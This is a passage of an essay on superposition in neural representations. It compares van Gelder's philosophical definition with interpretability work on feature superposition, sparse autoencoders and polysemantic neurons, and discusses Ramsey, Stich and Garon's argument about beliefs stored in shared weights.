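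A medium with no separate parts trivially meets the condition that every part helps encode every content. For example, a dial that points to 45 also encodes both numbers, and the dial counts as one part. The beach flag qualifies for the same reason. To exclude such cases, the definition must require at least two parts, and whatever justifies dividing the medium into parts must also justify not merging them.

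One could also require that the system can retrieve each content separately, as a network can do with dot products when it holds a sum of vectors. The beach flag fails this requirement if there is no flag for a strong current with a lifeguard on duty. A strong current and the absence of a lifeguard then always appear together in the code, so a swimmer can only respond to them together.

Retrieval should require only that the system can respond to a difference in one content while the other stays the same, whether or not it first extracts a separate copy. Blank and colleagues point out that a classical program must remove the first three items from a list before it can test the fourth. A network can sometimes operate in one step on a pattern that encodes a whole structure, without unpacking it.

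This requirement does not exclude the number $45 = 3^2 \times 5^1$, which encodes $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. A computer with a program for dividing by 3 and by 5 can respond to $a$ and $b$ separately, so 45 is a superposed representation in that computer, though not in one that only uses 45 as a price. Requiring that the system be able to operate on all the contents together, which Frady and colleagues count among the advantages of superposition, would not exclude 45 either, because squaring it gives $2025 = 3^4 \times 5^2$, which doubles both $a$ and $b$ in a single operation.

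The definition could instead require that a single weighted sum can retrieve each content. This would exclude 45, but also much of what the dense code represents.

The clearest remaining difference between 45 and a sum of long random vectors is how they respond to damage. One flipped bit in the register destroys both contents, whereas a long vector can lose half its entries and still be readable. But van Gelder's definition is about sharing, which does not make a code robust. The dense code is also fragile, since flipping any bit turns one object into another. It seems better to accept that an ordinary computer can hold superposed representations, and to treat resistance to damage as a separate property. This weakens the connection between superposition and connectionism, but it does not contradict van Gelder's claim about symbols, since he already held that Gödel numbers are not symbolic.

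### Haugeland's alternative

A better account of parts and contents might still repair the definition despite all of these objections. But in *Distributed vs. local representation*, van Gelder later raised a doubt about any definition based on how contents correspond to resources, and he mentioned an alternative from a 1991 paper by John Haugeland.

Haugeland's essay "Representational Genera", summarised in the philosopher Martin Roth's blog post *Haugeland on Representational Genera*, is about what separates the most basic kinds of representation. Haugeland ultimately wanted to know whether distributed representation is one of these kinds, but he began with the difference between language and pictures. On what he called the "canonical" account, a sentence and a picture can have the same content, such as a dog, and differ only in how they are related to it. Van Gelder's definition of distribution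 likewise describes how a system encodes its contents and does not restrict what they are.

Haugeland rejected the canonical account. One of his arguments concerns attempts to translate between the two kinds of representation. Someone might photograph a page of writing and claim to have turned a description into a picture. Haugeland replied that the photograph only records the description. It represents a page with marks on it, not what the words describe, even though a reader may be able to make out the words.

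Haugeland concluded that language and pictures represent different things. The sentence "the Earth is round" picks out an object and gives it a property. A silhouette of the Earth does neither, because its content is a pattern of light and dark from some viewpoint. If the Earth were transparent, the sentence could still be true, but the silhouette would be wrong. In Haugeland's terms, sentences represent "absolute" elements and pictures represent "relative" ones. Describing a photograph of a crime scene therefore takes knowledge of the world, because someone has to work out which objects and properties would normally produce that pattern of light.

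If Haugeland is right, superposition is a method of encoding that different basic kinds of representation can share, as two of the standard examples suggest. A hologram represents light from a scene, so its content is much closer to a photograph's than to a sentence's, even though the plate is fully superposed. It would therefore count as a kind of picture, contrary to van Gelder's claim that distributed representations are not pictorial. Smolensky's patterns can represent the position of each letter in a string, which looks like the content of a symbolic expression.

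One could object that Smolensky's patterns only record strings, as the photograph records a page. The objection holds if the system uses a pattern only to reconstruct a string that some other process then interprets. But if the system acts directly on the pattern to deal with whatever the string is about, the pattern seems to represent that subject matter itself.

For distribution to be a basic kind in Haugeland's sense, distributed representations would need a characteristic type of content that sentences and pictures lack. Someone might suggest, for example, that a trained network represents a range of graded similarities instead of a list of separate facts. Whether its units were shared would then not matter. A network with a separate unit for each item could be distributed if it had the right content, and a fully superposed one might not be. Researchers would have to classify a network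 by studying what it represents instead of counting the units that each content uses.

The argument depends on what "content" means. In a footnote added in 1997, Haugeland explained that he meant the represented object itself, as the representation presents it. Most philosophers use the word for whatever determines which object a representation is about. A reader commenting on Roth's post replied that a sentence and a picture can be about the same object and properties. On that view, they differ in how they present the object, which is close to the account Haugeland rejected.

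Another reader thought that the two kinds of representation lie at the ends of a continuum. A full-scale model reproduces nearly everything about an object. A photograph loses the third dimension, and a drawing may reduce a nose to a dot. The London Underground map keeps only a few relations between stations, and a sentence keeps almost none. This reader was inclined to call the difference one of format. Roth answered that photographs have no subject and predicate, so a photograph of his cat does not express the claim that the animal is a cat.

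Philosophers still disagree about how to sort mental states into kinds. Kevin Lande argues that one guide is how a state is built from its parts. Seeing the shape of a mountain ridge, for instance, may involve separate representations of each peak and dip. If evidence about how states are built is relevant, so is the relation between contents and the resources that represent them, and van Gelder's general strategy remains reasonable. But he would still have to show that superposition is what makes distributed representation a distinct kind.

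### An amended criterion

The definition can survive the objections about shared features, axes and the counting of contents if it becomes more specific. Two contents are superposed in a resource if:

1. The resource has at least two parts, and either the system's processing or the damage under study acts on those parts separately.
2. The system can respond to each content separately.
3. At least one part helps to encode both contents, and it has no constant content of its own that the system uses and that explains its role in both.

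Anyone applying the criterion also has to say whether the contents share the parts at the same time or at different times, how large the shared portion is, and how to test whether a part "helps to encode" a content.

The third condition also makes the amount of overlap the definition requires less important. If later units use the green unit as a signal for green, the semi-local code no longer counts as superposed for whole objects, however low the threshold. Fewer representations can now be both superposed and symbolic.

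No condition of this kind answers Haugeland's objection. Van Gelder would have to give up the claim that superposition is the essence of distributed representation, or defend it on other grounds. His argument that fully superposed representations are not symbolic does not depend on that claim, because it relies only on his definition of a symbolic scheme.

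## Superposition in the activations of trained networks

Interpretability researchers say that a layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the standard account of this idea in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where they trained small networks to show that it can happen.

### More features than dimensions

A feature here is a property of the input, such as "shows a dog's snout" or "is written in French", and each feature has a direction in activation space. If feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ and strength $x_i$, the layer's activations are

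$$h = x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + \dots + x_nw_n.$$

If $n$ is larger than the number of units, $m$, the directions cannot all be orthogonal. This causes crosstalk, which Elhage and colleagues call interference.

Any claim about how many features a layer represents depends on what counts as one feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions without committing to any, but they wrote with one in mind, which says that features are the properties that would have neurons of their own in a sufficiently large network. On that definition, a layer in superposition is a compressed version of a larger layer with a local code. Van Gelder's definition takes the contents as given and involves no comparison with an ideal network.

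Recent papers mostly keep the numerical definition. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, define a layer as being in superposition if its activations are a linear function of the features and it has fewer units than features. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, add that far fewer features are active at once than there are units, and that there are far fewer units than features. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* uses an additive definition that doesn't compare the number of features with the number of units, so even a local code meets it.

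That paper also gives the example of release dates in the language model Llama 2-7b. The release dates of songs, films and books lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Weighted sums of the activations can predict several functions of the date, including ones that roughly pick out single decades. Someone could therefore count the date as one feature or as several, and the choice affects whether features outnumber dimensions.

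### Three features at 120 degrees

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the idea with three colours in two dimensions. Let the directions be

$$w_{\text{red}} = (1, 0), \qquad w_{\text{green}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad w_{\text{blue}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

These point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart. Each has a dot product of 1 with itself and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ with each of the others. No three directions in a plane come closer to being orthogonal, because the largest overlap between $n$ directions in $m$ dimensions is always at least

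$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}},$$

which is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ for $n = 3$ and $m = 2$.

To read the features back, Elhage and colleagues take the dot product of the state with every direction, add a constant called a bias, and replace negative results with zero. This last step is called a ReLU. If the directions are the columns of a matrix $W$, the whole calculation is

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b).$$

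With no bias and every active feature at strength 1, it gives these results:

| Active features | State | Dot products (red, green, blue) | Read-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $(1, 0)$ | $1, -\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{1}{2}$ | $1, 0, 0$ |
| Red and green | $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}, -1$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}, 0$ |
| All three | $(0, 0)$ | $0, 0, 0$ | $0, 0, 0$ |

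The read-out is exact when one feature is active. With two features of equal strength, it identifies both but halves their strengths, and with three it detects none. Unequal strengths can also hide the weaker feature. If red has strength 1 and green has strength 0.4, the dot products are 0.8 for red and −0.1 for green, so the read-out misses green.

Some of these errors come from the read-out, not the state. When at most two colours are active, each state corresponds to only one combination of strengths, which a more elaborate read-out could recover exactly. If all three can be active, the state itself is ambiguous. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that red at $\tfrac{1}{3}$ gives the same state as red at 1 with green and blue at $\tfrac{2}{3}$.

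Whether the scheme is worth using depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each colour is active with probability $p$, independently of the others and always at strength 1. The squared error of the read-out is 0 for one active colour, $\tfrac{1}{2}$ for two and 3 for three, so on average it is

$$3p^2(1-p)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + 3p^3 = \tfrac{3}{2}p^2(1+p).$$

The alternative is to give red and green a unit each and always guess $p$ for blue, which has an average error of $p(1-p)$. The triangle has a lower error whenever $p$ is below one third. At $p = 0.1$ its error is 0.0165, compared with 0.09 for the alternative, and at $p = 0.01$ its error is about 65 times smaller than the alternative's. At $p = 0.5$ its error is more than twice as large. Researchers call rarely active features sparse, and this sparsity makes superposition worthwhile.

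The ReLU is just as necessary. Without it, activating only red would give an output of 1 for red and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ for both green and blue, so even a single active feature would cause errors. Elhage and colleagues note that a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

*Toy Models of Superposition* describes a set of networks trained to compress 20 features, each less important than the one before, into five dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually active, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. When the features were active less often, the networks stored more than five, at first by arranging some in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions.

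In larger networks, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, this arrangement of two features per dimension persisted over a wide range of sparsity. This may be because the ReLU removes negative interference, which therefore causes no error when only one feature is active, and $m$ dimensions can hold at most $2m$ directions if no two have a positive dot product. Storing more features than that creates some positive interference, which a network can reduce with a slightly negative bias.

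With a suitable bias, the read-out can work for much larger sets of features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that it can identify exactly which features are active, with high probability, if the directions are spread evenly enough and the expected number of active features is at most on the order of $m/\log n$. If the read-out must work for every combination of active features, the limit is lower, on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ for the most regular arrangements.

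### Comparison with van Gelder's criterion

Red has the direction $(1, 0)$, so the second unit helps to encode only green and blue, while the first helps to encode all three colours. Deleting the second unit leaves only red's read-out unchanged. The superposition is therefore partial by van Gelder's definition, although the layer has more features than dimensions.

Features can share units much less than this. In a layer of 1,000 units, for example, 999 features could have a unit each, while the last unit represents two more, one with positive activations and the other with negative ones. This layer counts as being in superposition because it represents 1,001 features in 1,000 dimensions, but only one of the 500,500 possible pairs of features shares a unit. At least one pair must share a unit because there are more features than units. Feature superposition therefore implies some superposition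 in van Gelder's sense, but it does not imply full superposition.

The rotated pair of features is the reverse case. Each of the two units carried both features, so the layer was fully superposed by van Gelder's definition, even though it had only two features in two dimensions. Rotation also affects the triangle. If all three of its directions turn by 15 degrees, none of them lies along an axis, and the partial superposition becomes full. The dot products, the interference and the read-out stay the same.

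Feature superposition also falls between the two readings of van Gelder's phrase "encodes many contents". The triangle works best when it represents one colour at a time, which is all the occasion reading requires. It can represent two colours at once, as the simultaneous reading requires, but less accurately. Two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension cancel if both are fully active, so the dimension can represent only one of them at a time. Sparsity lets a layer hold more features, but it also means that the layer seldom has to represent many of them at once.

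### Composition, superposition and polysemantic units

Olah used Thorpe's four codes for coloured shapes to distinguish superposition from composition, which means representing an object through several independent features. Olah treats these as separate properties, and a code can have either, both or neither. People usually place the four codes on a single scale from local to distributed.

| Code | Features | Units | Composition | Superposition |
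|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 objects | 16 | No | No |
| Semi-local | 8 colours and shapes | 8 | Yes | No |
| Semi-distributed | 8 colours and shapes | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Dense | 16 objects | 4 | No | Yes |

The two properties compete for the same patterns, but a code can have some of both if some features never occur together. For example, one object is never both green and red, so the semi-distributed code can use the pattern for that combination to represent yellow.

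Composition can look like superposition in a real network. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) tested language models with sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to a chosen number of units. If one unit predicts a feature poorly but several predict it well, the feature is distributed over those units. This does not establish that each unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features, or that the layer is in superposition. A network could detect "athlete" with one unit for footballers, another for swimmers, and so on, without any of these units responding to unrelated features. It could also detect living female footballers by combining a unit for "living", one for "female" and one for "plays football".

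The first case is easy to recognise because each athlete activates only one of the units. In the second, all three units are active together, as they might be in superposition. To distinguish this case from superposition, one would have to examine what else each unit responds to.

Polysemantic units do not prove superposition either. The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes several other causes of polysemanticity. A layer may have fewer features than units, but with the feature directions at an angle to the axes, as in the rotated pair. Training may stop at a workable but untidy solution, or a unit may represent a mixture of two features that usually occur together.

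The task itself can also mix features. A network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right].$$

The layer's units then respond to sums and differences of $x$ and $y$. They seem polysemantic to someone looking for units that represent $x$ or $y$, but superposition is not the cause, because the layer has at least two units and carries only two features. The essay still describes superposition as a probable cause of much of the polysemanticity in real networks. Van Gelder's criterion can be applied without knowing the cause, because the units are shared in all of these cases.

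### Are the hidden units of trained networks shared?

Connectionists began to measure sharing soon after van Gelder published his definition. Browne (1996), in *Measuring distribution in distributed representations*, cited van Gelder's 1992 paper and proposed a measure of how distributed a hidden layer is, for networks with on-off inputs. A single figure for a whole layer can hide large differences between its units. In the network with 16 hidden units that Medler, Dawson and Kingstone damaged one unit at a time, some units had much more local functions than others.

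The type of unit affects whether a trained network develops localist units. Bowers describes a study in which Berkeley and colleagues trained small networks on complex problems and plotted each hidden unit's response to every input. They found some localist units in networks whose units respond most strongly to a middle range of total input, but none in networks with the more common type of unit, whose response rises steadily with total input.

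The network's task also matters. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) trained networks to repeat lists of words in order. Each network had 30 input units and 30 output units for speech sounds, 200 hidden units, and recurrent connections, which feed the hidden layer's activity back into itself so that it can hold earlier words. Each word combined three sounds, with ten options for each position, so there were 1,000 possible words. One network learned 30 of them and another learned 300. Each network trained on lists of up to nine words until it could recall six familiar words about half the time, which took 3 million trials with the 30-word vocabulary and 15 million with the 300-word vocabulary.

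Both networks could recall familiar words, but on new words the one with the small vocabulary failed badly and the one with the large vocabulary did very well. Bowers and colleagues then recorded from the hidden units and removed them one at a time. Both methods indicated that the network that succeeded with new words had localist codes. Bowers and colleagues had predicted the same difference among earlier networks of this type, and their analysis confirmed it.

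Bowers explains such results by the superposition catastrophe. In his summary, networks learn distributed codes if they have to recall one item at a time and localist codes if they have to hold several at once. The earlier study, *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, supports this, since its network had to keep several words active together and developed selective units. But Bowers and colleagues report that an earlier network by Botvinick and Plaut used a distributed code to recall lists of familiar letters, even though it had to hold several items. The pressure towards localist codes seems to be strongest when a network must also deal with new combinations.

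Frequent joint activity also favours less sharing in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, although these are quite different networks. Features that are often active together interfere more, and the most important ones each had their own dimension.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for shared units in seven language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and the study covered more than 100 features. One experiment used 21 compound expressions, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many single units seemed to distinguish an expression almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same units also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

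In one layer, three units responded to "social security", but each also responded to different unrelated phrases. No single unit could identify the expression, but the sum of their activations separated it almost perfectly from everything else tested, because the unrelated phrases rarely activated all three units strongly. This is good evidence of shared units, at least on the occasion reading. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given position in a text, so the layer never has to represent two of them at the same position. The result also shows only that the expression can be read from the activations, not that later layers sum these three units.

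The same models had units that seemed to represent only one feature. The smallest model had one that was active for French text, and keeping it at zero raised the model's prediction error on French by 8% on average, while other languages were nearly unaffected. In the largest model, removing a comparable unit raised the error by only 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues found such units mainly in the middle layers and signs of heavy superposition in the first quarter of the layers. They warned that it is hard to prove that a unit has only one role, because it might also respond to something too rare to appear in the test data.

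Methods that look only for what activates a unit most strongly do not reveal its weaker responses. Bowers cites many studies that found highly selective units in deep networks, and some of these studies used such a method, generating images to excite a chosen unit as much as possible. According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of the language model GPT-2, and only 5,203 of the explanations (under 2%) accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. The other neurons might still each have a single role that is hard to describe briefly.

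### Dictionaries of features

If features do not line up with units, researchers can look for the features' directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called a dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports three dictionaries for the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active for each token, and their sums accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

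Many entries had clear meanings. One was active for the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. But the researchers chose the size of each dictionary, so it doesn't measure how many features the model has. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving nearly 12 million that were. Some of these may split one feature of the model into several, and the unexplained variance may contain features that no entry captures.

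These dictionaries describe the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of the model adds its output. Gurnee and colleagues note that the residual stream has no privileged basis, so evidence for feature superposition there is hard to translate into van Gelder's terms. His criterion is better applied to the units between a model's layers of weights, which do have a privileged basis.

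Liu and colleagues approached the question by comparing networks. Some standard similarity measures check whether the same pairs of inputs produce similar activations in both networks, while others check whether a weighted sum of one network's activations can predict the other's. If two networks represent the same 1,000 features but each compresses them at random into 100 units, the first kind gives a similarity of only about 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match. For pairs of trained vision and language networks, they found that features from sparse autoencoders matched better than the raw activations did.

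Rotating the axes does not change these measures, so an ordinary rotated code cannot explain the difference. The description of the result as consistent with superposition is suitably cautious, because a layer that gave some features much more weight than others could also lower some of these measures without having more features than dimensions.

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have generally treated feature superposition as a well-supported hypothesis. Klindt and colleagues trace work on sparse codes from early word vectors to language models, much of which found that sparse features were easier for people to interpret. In a 2012 study of word vectors, precision on an interpretability test was 92% for sparse features and 46% for the standard alternative. *The Inevitable Catastrophe of Neuronal Polysemanticity*, a conference abstract, says that researchers have observed polysemantic neurons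 in most deep networks, but presents feature superposition as a hypothesis about their cause.

### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights can meet the same definitions. Suppose the input to an untrained layer carries 1,000 sparse features and the layer has 200 units that add up their inputs with random weights. Its activations are a linear function of more features than it has units, which is all that Liu and colleagues' definition requires. Liu and colleagues used random matrices of this kind in their simulations. The features can still be read out in some cases. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that the ReLU read-out also works with high probability for random directions, as long as the number of active features is at most on the order of $\sqrt{m/\log n}$.

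Van Gelder's criterion is no better at distinguishing trained networks from untrained ones. Random weights are almost never exactly zero, so every unit in the untrained layer helps encode every feature, and the layer is fully superposed. The amended criterion does not help much, since a change in any one feature would still affect later units. One could reply that an untrained network represents nothing, because its states do not yet have a function. But then what distinguishes the trained network is that its states have content, not that they are superposed.

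The amount of overlap between features is also an unreliable sign. Elhage and colleagues measure how much a feature shares its dimension by adding up the squared dot products of its direction with all the directions in the layer, including itself. For $n$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, the average of this sum is at least $n/m$. For random directions, its expected value is $1 + (n-1)/m$. With three features in two dimensions, the lowest possible average is 1.5 and the expected value for random directions is 2. With 400 features in 30 dimensions, the two values are about 13.3 and 14.3, which are harder to tell apart because the difference is proportionally smaller. *how much superposition is there* calculates the overlap to expect from random directions, with simulations of up to 32,768 directions, which allows a similar comparison for larger dictionaries.

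A random layer is a limited control because it can only mix features that are already present in linear form in its input. "Contains sarcasm" is a complicated function of the words in a text, and there is no reason to expect a random network to compute it. Dictionary learning therefore needs a comparison with the same network with randomised weights. If the features from the randomised network seemed just as meaningful, their meaning would have to come largely from the text and the autoencoder rather than from what the network had learned.

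Experiments that alter a feature provide better evidence of learning. Strengthening features in Claude 3 Sonnet changed its output in ways that matched the features' interpretations. In Llama 2-7b, moving the activations along the curve for release dates changed the year the model gave for a song, film or book. These experiments show that the models use the features, whether or not the features share units. Training often reduces this sharing. The untrained layer mixes everything, but the trained networks had units for French text, localist codes for words, and separate dimensions for the most important features.

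## Superposition in the weights of trained networks

A network's weights simultaneously encode everything it has learned, so they seem the best place to look for superposition on the simultaneous reading. In the matrix with two associations, the storage rule specified how much each association contributed to each weight. Training a network with several layers leaves no record of these contributions. One can delete a weight and see which answers change, but it is unclear whether this reveals what the weight encodes.

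### When every weight affects every answer

Suppose the café installs a new network with two input units, two hidden units and one output unit:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + 3x_2), \qquad y = 2h_1 - h_2.$$

The codes are also new. Coffee is $(1, 1)$, tea is $(1, 2)$ and cocoa is $(2, 1)$, and their prices come out as 2, 1 and 5. The ReLU has no effect here because the hidden units' totals are all positive. The table shows how much each price falls if one weight is deleted. A negative number means the price rises.

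| Deleted weight | Coffee | Tea | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ to $h_1$ | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| $x_2$ to $h_1$ | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| $x_1$ to $h_2$ | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| $x_2$ to $h_2$ | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| $h_1$ to $y$ | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| $h_2$ to $y$ | −4 | −7 | −5 |

Deleting any weight changes every price, so by the removal test the six weights fully superpose the three associations. But six random weights would usually pass the test too, whatever prices they produced. All six weights also affect the price of 8 given for the input $(3, 1)$, which is not the code for any drink. If "takes part in encoding" only means "makes a causal difference", almost any densely connected network is fully superposed.

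The deletions also don't measure each weight's share of a price. The coffee column adds up to 4, twice the price of coffee, because each path from input to output passes through two weights, and deleting either one removes the whole path.

The case of cocoa is more serious because all six weights pass the removal test for it, even though the network can get its price right without storing anything about cocoa in particular. For these three drinks, the network computes only $y = 3x_1 - x_2$. Cocoa's code is three times coffee's minus tea's, so its price must be three times coffee's minus tea's. Any network that follows this linear rule and gets coffee and tea right will also get cocoa right.

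A stronger reading of the criterion requires each weight to have a definite share for each content, so that

$$w = w^{(1)} + w^{(2)} + \dots + w^{(n)}.$$

The shares for one content must be enough for the network to give the right answer for it, and removing the shares for other contents, in any combination, must not change that answer. A weight then helps encode a content if its share for that content is not zero. The matrix with two associations meets these conditions, but the café's new network does not meet them for all three drinks, because cocoa has no share of its own.

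### Sixteen propositions and one more

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) made the best-known philosophical argument about shared weights in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, beliefs as common sense conceives of them do not exist.

In common-sense psychology, beliefs are meaningful states that people can gain or lose one at a time, and that can cause behaviour separately. Ramsey and colleagues called this "propositional modularity". In their example, Inspector Clouseau believes that the butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. He also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either of these last two beliefs could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and on the common-sense view there is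 a fact about which one did.

To show how a network could lack such states, Ramsey and colleagues trained "Network A" to judge 16 propositions, ten true ones such as "Dogs have fur" and six false ones such as "Fish have legs". The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight input units encoded the subject and eight encoded the rest of the proposition, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

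They then trained "Network B" in the same way on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in "many and widespread" ways, and the differences did not correspond to the added proposition. In a semantic network, by contrast, someone could add a proposition as a new node with its own links without changing anything else.

Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no distinct part of either network stores any one proposition. In their view, it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition helped to cause a given answer. They added that the many possible networks that store "Dogs have fur" need not share any feature that connectionist theory can describe, whereas common sense treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a psychological kind.

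The comparison between Networks A and B is weak evidence about where Network B stores the extra proposition, because two networks that learn the same propositions can end up with very different weights if they start from different random values. A better experiment would train several networks on the original sixteen propositions to measure how much their weights differ, or would continue training Network A on the new proposition and record how its weights change.

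The input codes also imply less sharing than Ramsey and colleagues' description suggests. A connection from an input unit that is off has no effect on the answer. "Dogs have fur" turns on eight input units, so only 32 of the 64 connections into the hidden layer can affect its answer. The four connections to the output unit and the five biases can also affect it, which brings the total to 41 parameters. For "Fish have scales", the total is 33. The two propositions share 17 parameters, about 30% of the 57 that can affect either answer. For "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have fur", the figure is 67%. Network A is therefore only partially superposed by the removal test.

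The new proposition was also unusually easy to store separately. "Fish have eggs" turns on the ninth and tenth input units, which are off for all of the original sixteen propositions. Someone could add it to Network A without changing the other sixteen answers, by adjusting only the eight connections from those two units so that the hidden layer responds as it does to "Fish have gills". Training probably changed other weights too, so Network B may not store the proposition this way. But those eight connections affect only one of its seventeen propositions, contrary to the claim that every weight carries information about many. A different code for "eggs" would remove this exception.

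### Stored together but still separate

Van Gelder claims that a network can encode many contents together in the same weights. Ramsey and colleagues' argument can be taken to show also that the network encodes none of them individually. The matrix with two associations shows that the first claim does not imply the second. Subtracting $t_1x_1^{\top}$ from the matrix removes association A and leaves recall of association B perfect. When the key is $x_1$, the share for association B contributes nothing to the output. Each association can therefore be removed separately and can affect the output without the other, although the same eight weights store both.

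Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, challenged the argument on this point. They took the argument to assume that whenever the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation they encode must be active too. They offered a counterexample and concluded that connectionism and folk psychology are complementary theories with different limitations.

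A defender of the original argument could say that nothing in such examples has both properties, because what acts separately is not distributed. In the matrix, for instance, the network never handles a weight's two shares separately. But its response to each key does separate the two associations. Whether this answers the objection depends on whether a discrete belief needs a separate physical part or only a separate causal role.

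Ramsey and colleagues considered whether their networks might contain a hidden discrete code. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, but someone who knows the system can still delete that sentence alone. They admitted that they could not rule out something similar in their networks, and that finding it would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to their critics to show that such a code was likely.

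They rejected two proposals. One identified the belief that dogs have fur with the pattern of activity that this proposition produces in Network A's hidden units. They replied that people go on believing for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, whereas a pattern of activity disappears when the next input arrives. The other proposal identified the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. They objected that this would not allow Clouseau's belief about the hotel to play a part in his inference on one occasion and his belief about the train to do so on another.

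In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, the philosopher Frances Egan argued that common sense psychology places no substantive constraints on the underlying architecture. If she is right, no discovery about how weights store propositions could show that beliefs do not exist. Such a discovery could still refute a particular theory of how beliefs are stored.

### Causes or representations?

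In 1990, Ramsey and his co-authors still accepted that the weights of such networks collectively encode propositions. In his later book *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey argued that most of the things connectionists and other recent theorists call representations serve some other function.

Ramsey's opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, compares representations to the solid spheres that ancient astronomers thought carried the stars around the Earth. After Copernicus, the Earth's rotation explained why the stars appear to move without any need for the spheres, but astronomers kept them for decades. Ramsey thought that representation helps explain the mind in classical theories, but mostly not in the theories that replaced them. He argued that if any mechanism that causes a system's performance counts as encoding its knowledge, a purely mechanical theory of the mind becomes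 almost inconceivable, and "representation" means little more than a causally relevant inner state.

On this view, trained weights cause behaviour without representing anything, so they cannot be superposed in van Gelder's sense. The causal-difference objection was about which weights take part in encoding contents. Ramsey disputes that weights encode contents at all, and the stronger reading does not answer him. Even if someone worked out which share of each weight produces each answer, the result might only be a more detailed list of causes.

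A teleosemantic theory offers one possible answer. Training kept changes to Network A's weights because they improved its judgements about animals, so the weights arguably have the function of carrying that information. Ramsey could still ask what this function adds to an explanation of how the network works now.

### Clark's test

Andy Clark looked for evidence of superposition in how a system learns. His opponent, Marinov, had compared connectionist networks with ID3, a classical program that learns from examples by building a decision tree. Each branch of the tree tests one feature of the case, and the result determines the next test.

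Clark conceded in *Superpositional connectionism* that ID3 and a network are hard to tell apart once both have learned a task, because ID3 also learns from statistics. One can look for the difference in later training by bringing both systems to the same accuracy on one task, training them on a second, and then retesting them on the first. There is interference if performance on the first task gets worse, and transfer if the first task helps with the second.

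The café's new network gives a small illustration. For each drink, list how fast its price changes as each weight changes, and call this list $\nabla y$. If a training step changes each weight in proportion to its effect on coffee's price, the change in another drink's price is approximately

$$\Delta y_{\text{other}} \approx \frac{\nabla y_{\text{coffee}} \cdot \nabla y_{\text{other}}}{\nabla y_{\text{coffee}} \cdot \nabla y_{\text{coffee}}}\,\Delta y_{\text{coffee}}.$$

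With the weights in the table's order, the list is $(2, 2, -1, -1, 3, 4)$ for coffee and $(2, 4, -1, -2, 4, 7)$ for tea. The ratio is $55/35$, or about 1.57, so raising coffee's price by 0.10 in this way also raises tea's by about 0.16. A similar calculation gives about 0.14 for cocoa. With a price list, or a decision tree with a branch for each drink, one could change coffee's price alone.

Associations can share weights without interfering, however. In the matrix with two associations, the same kind of training step on association A leaves association B unchanged because their keys are orthogonal. Interference can also have causes other than sharing. ID3 chooses the questions that best separate its training examples, so adding examples can change the first question and, with it, the tree's answers to unfamiliar cases. A fair comparison must also give both systems the same access to old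 examples, since a network trained only on the new task is at a disadvantage if ID3 keeps the old data.

Clark's test can therefore distinguish many networks from many decision trees, but it does not establish the stronger reading, because random weights would also produce interference.

### Looking for the shares

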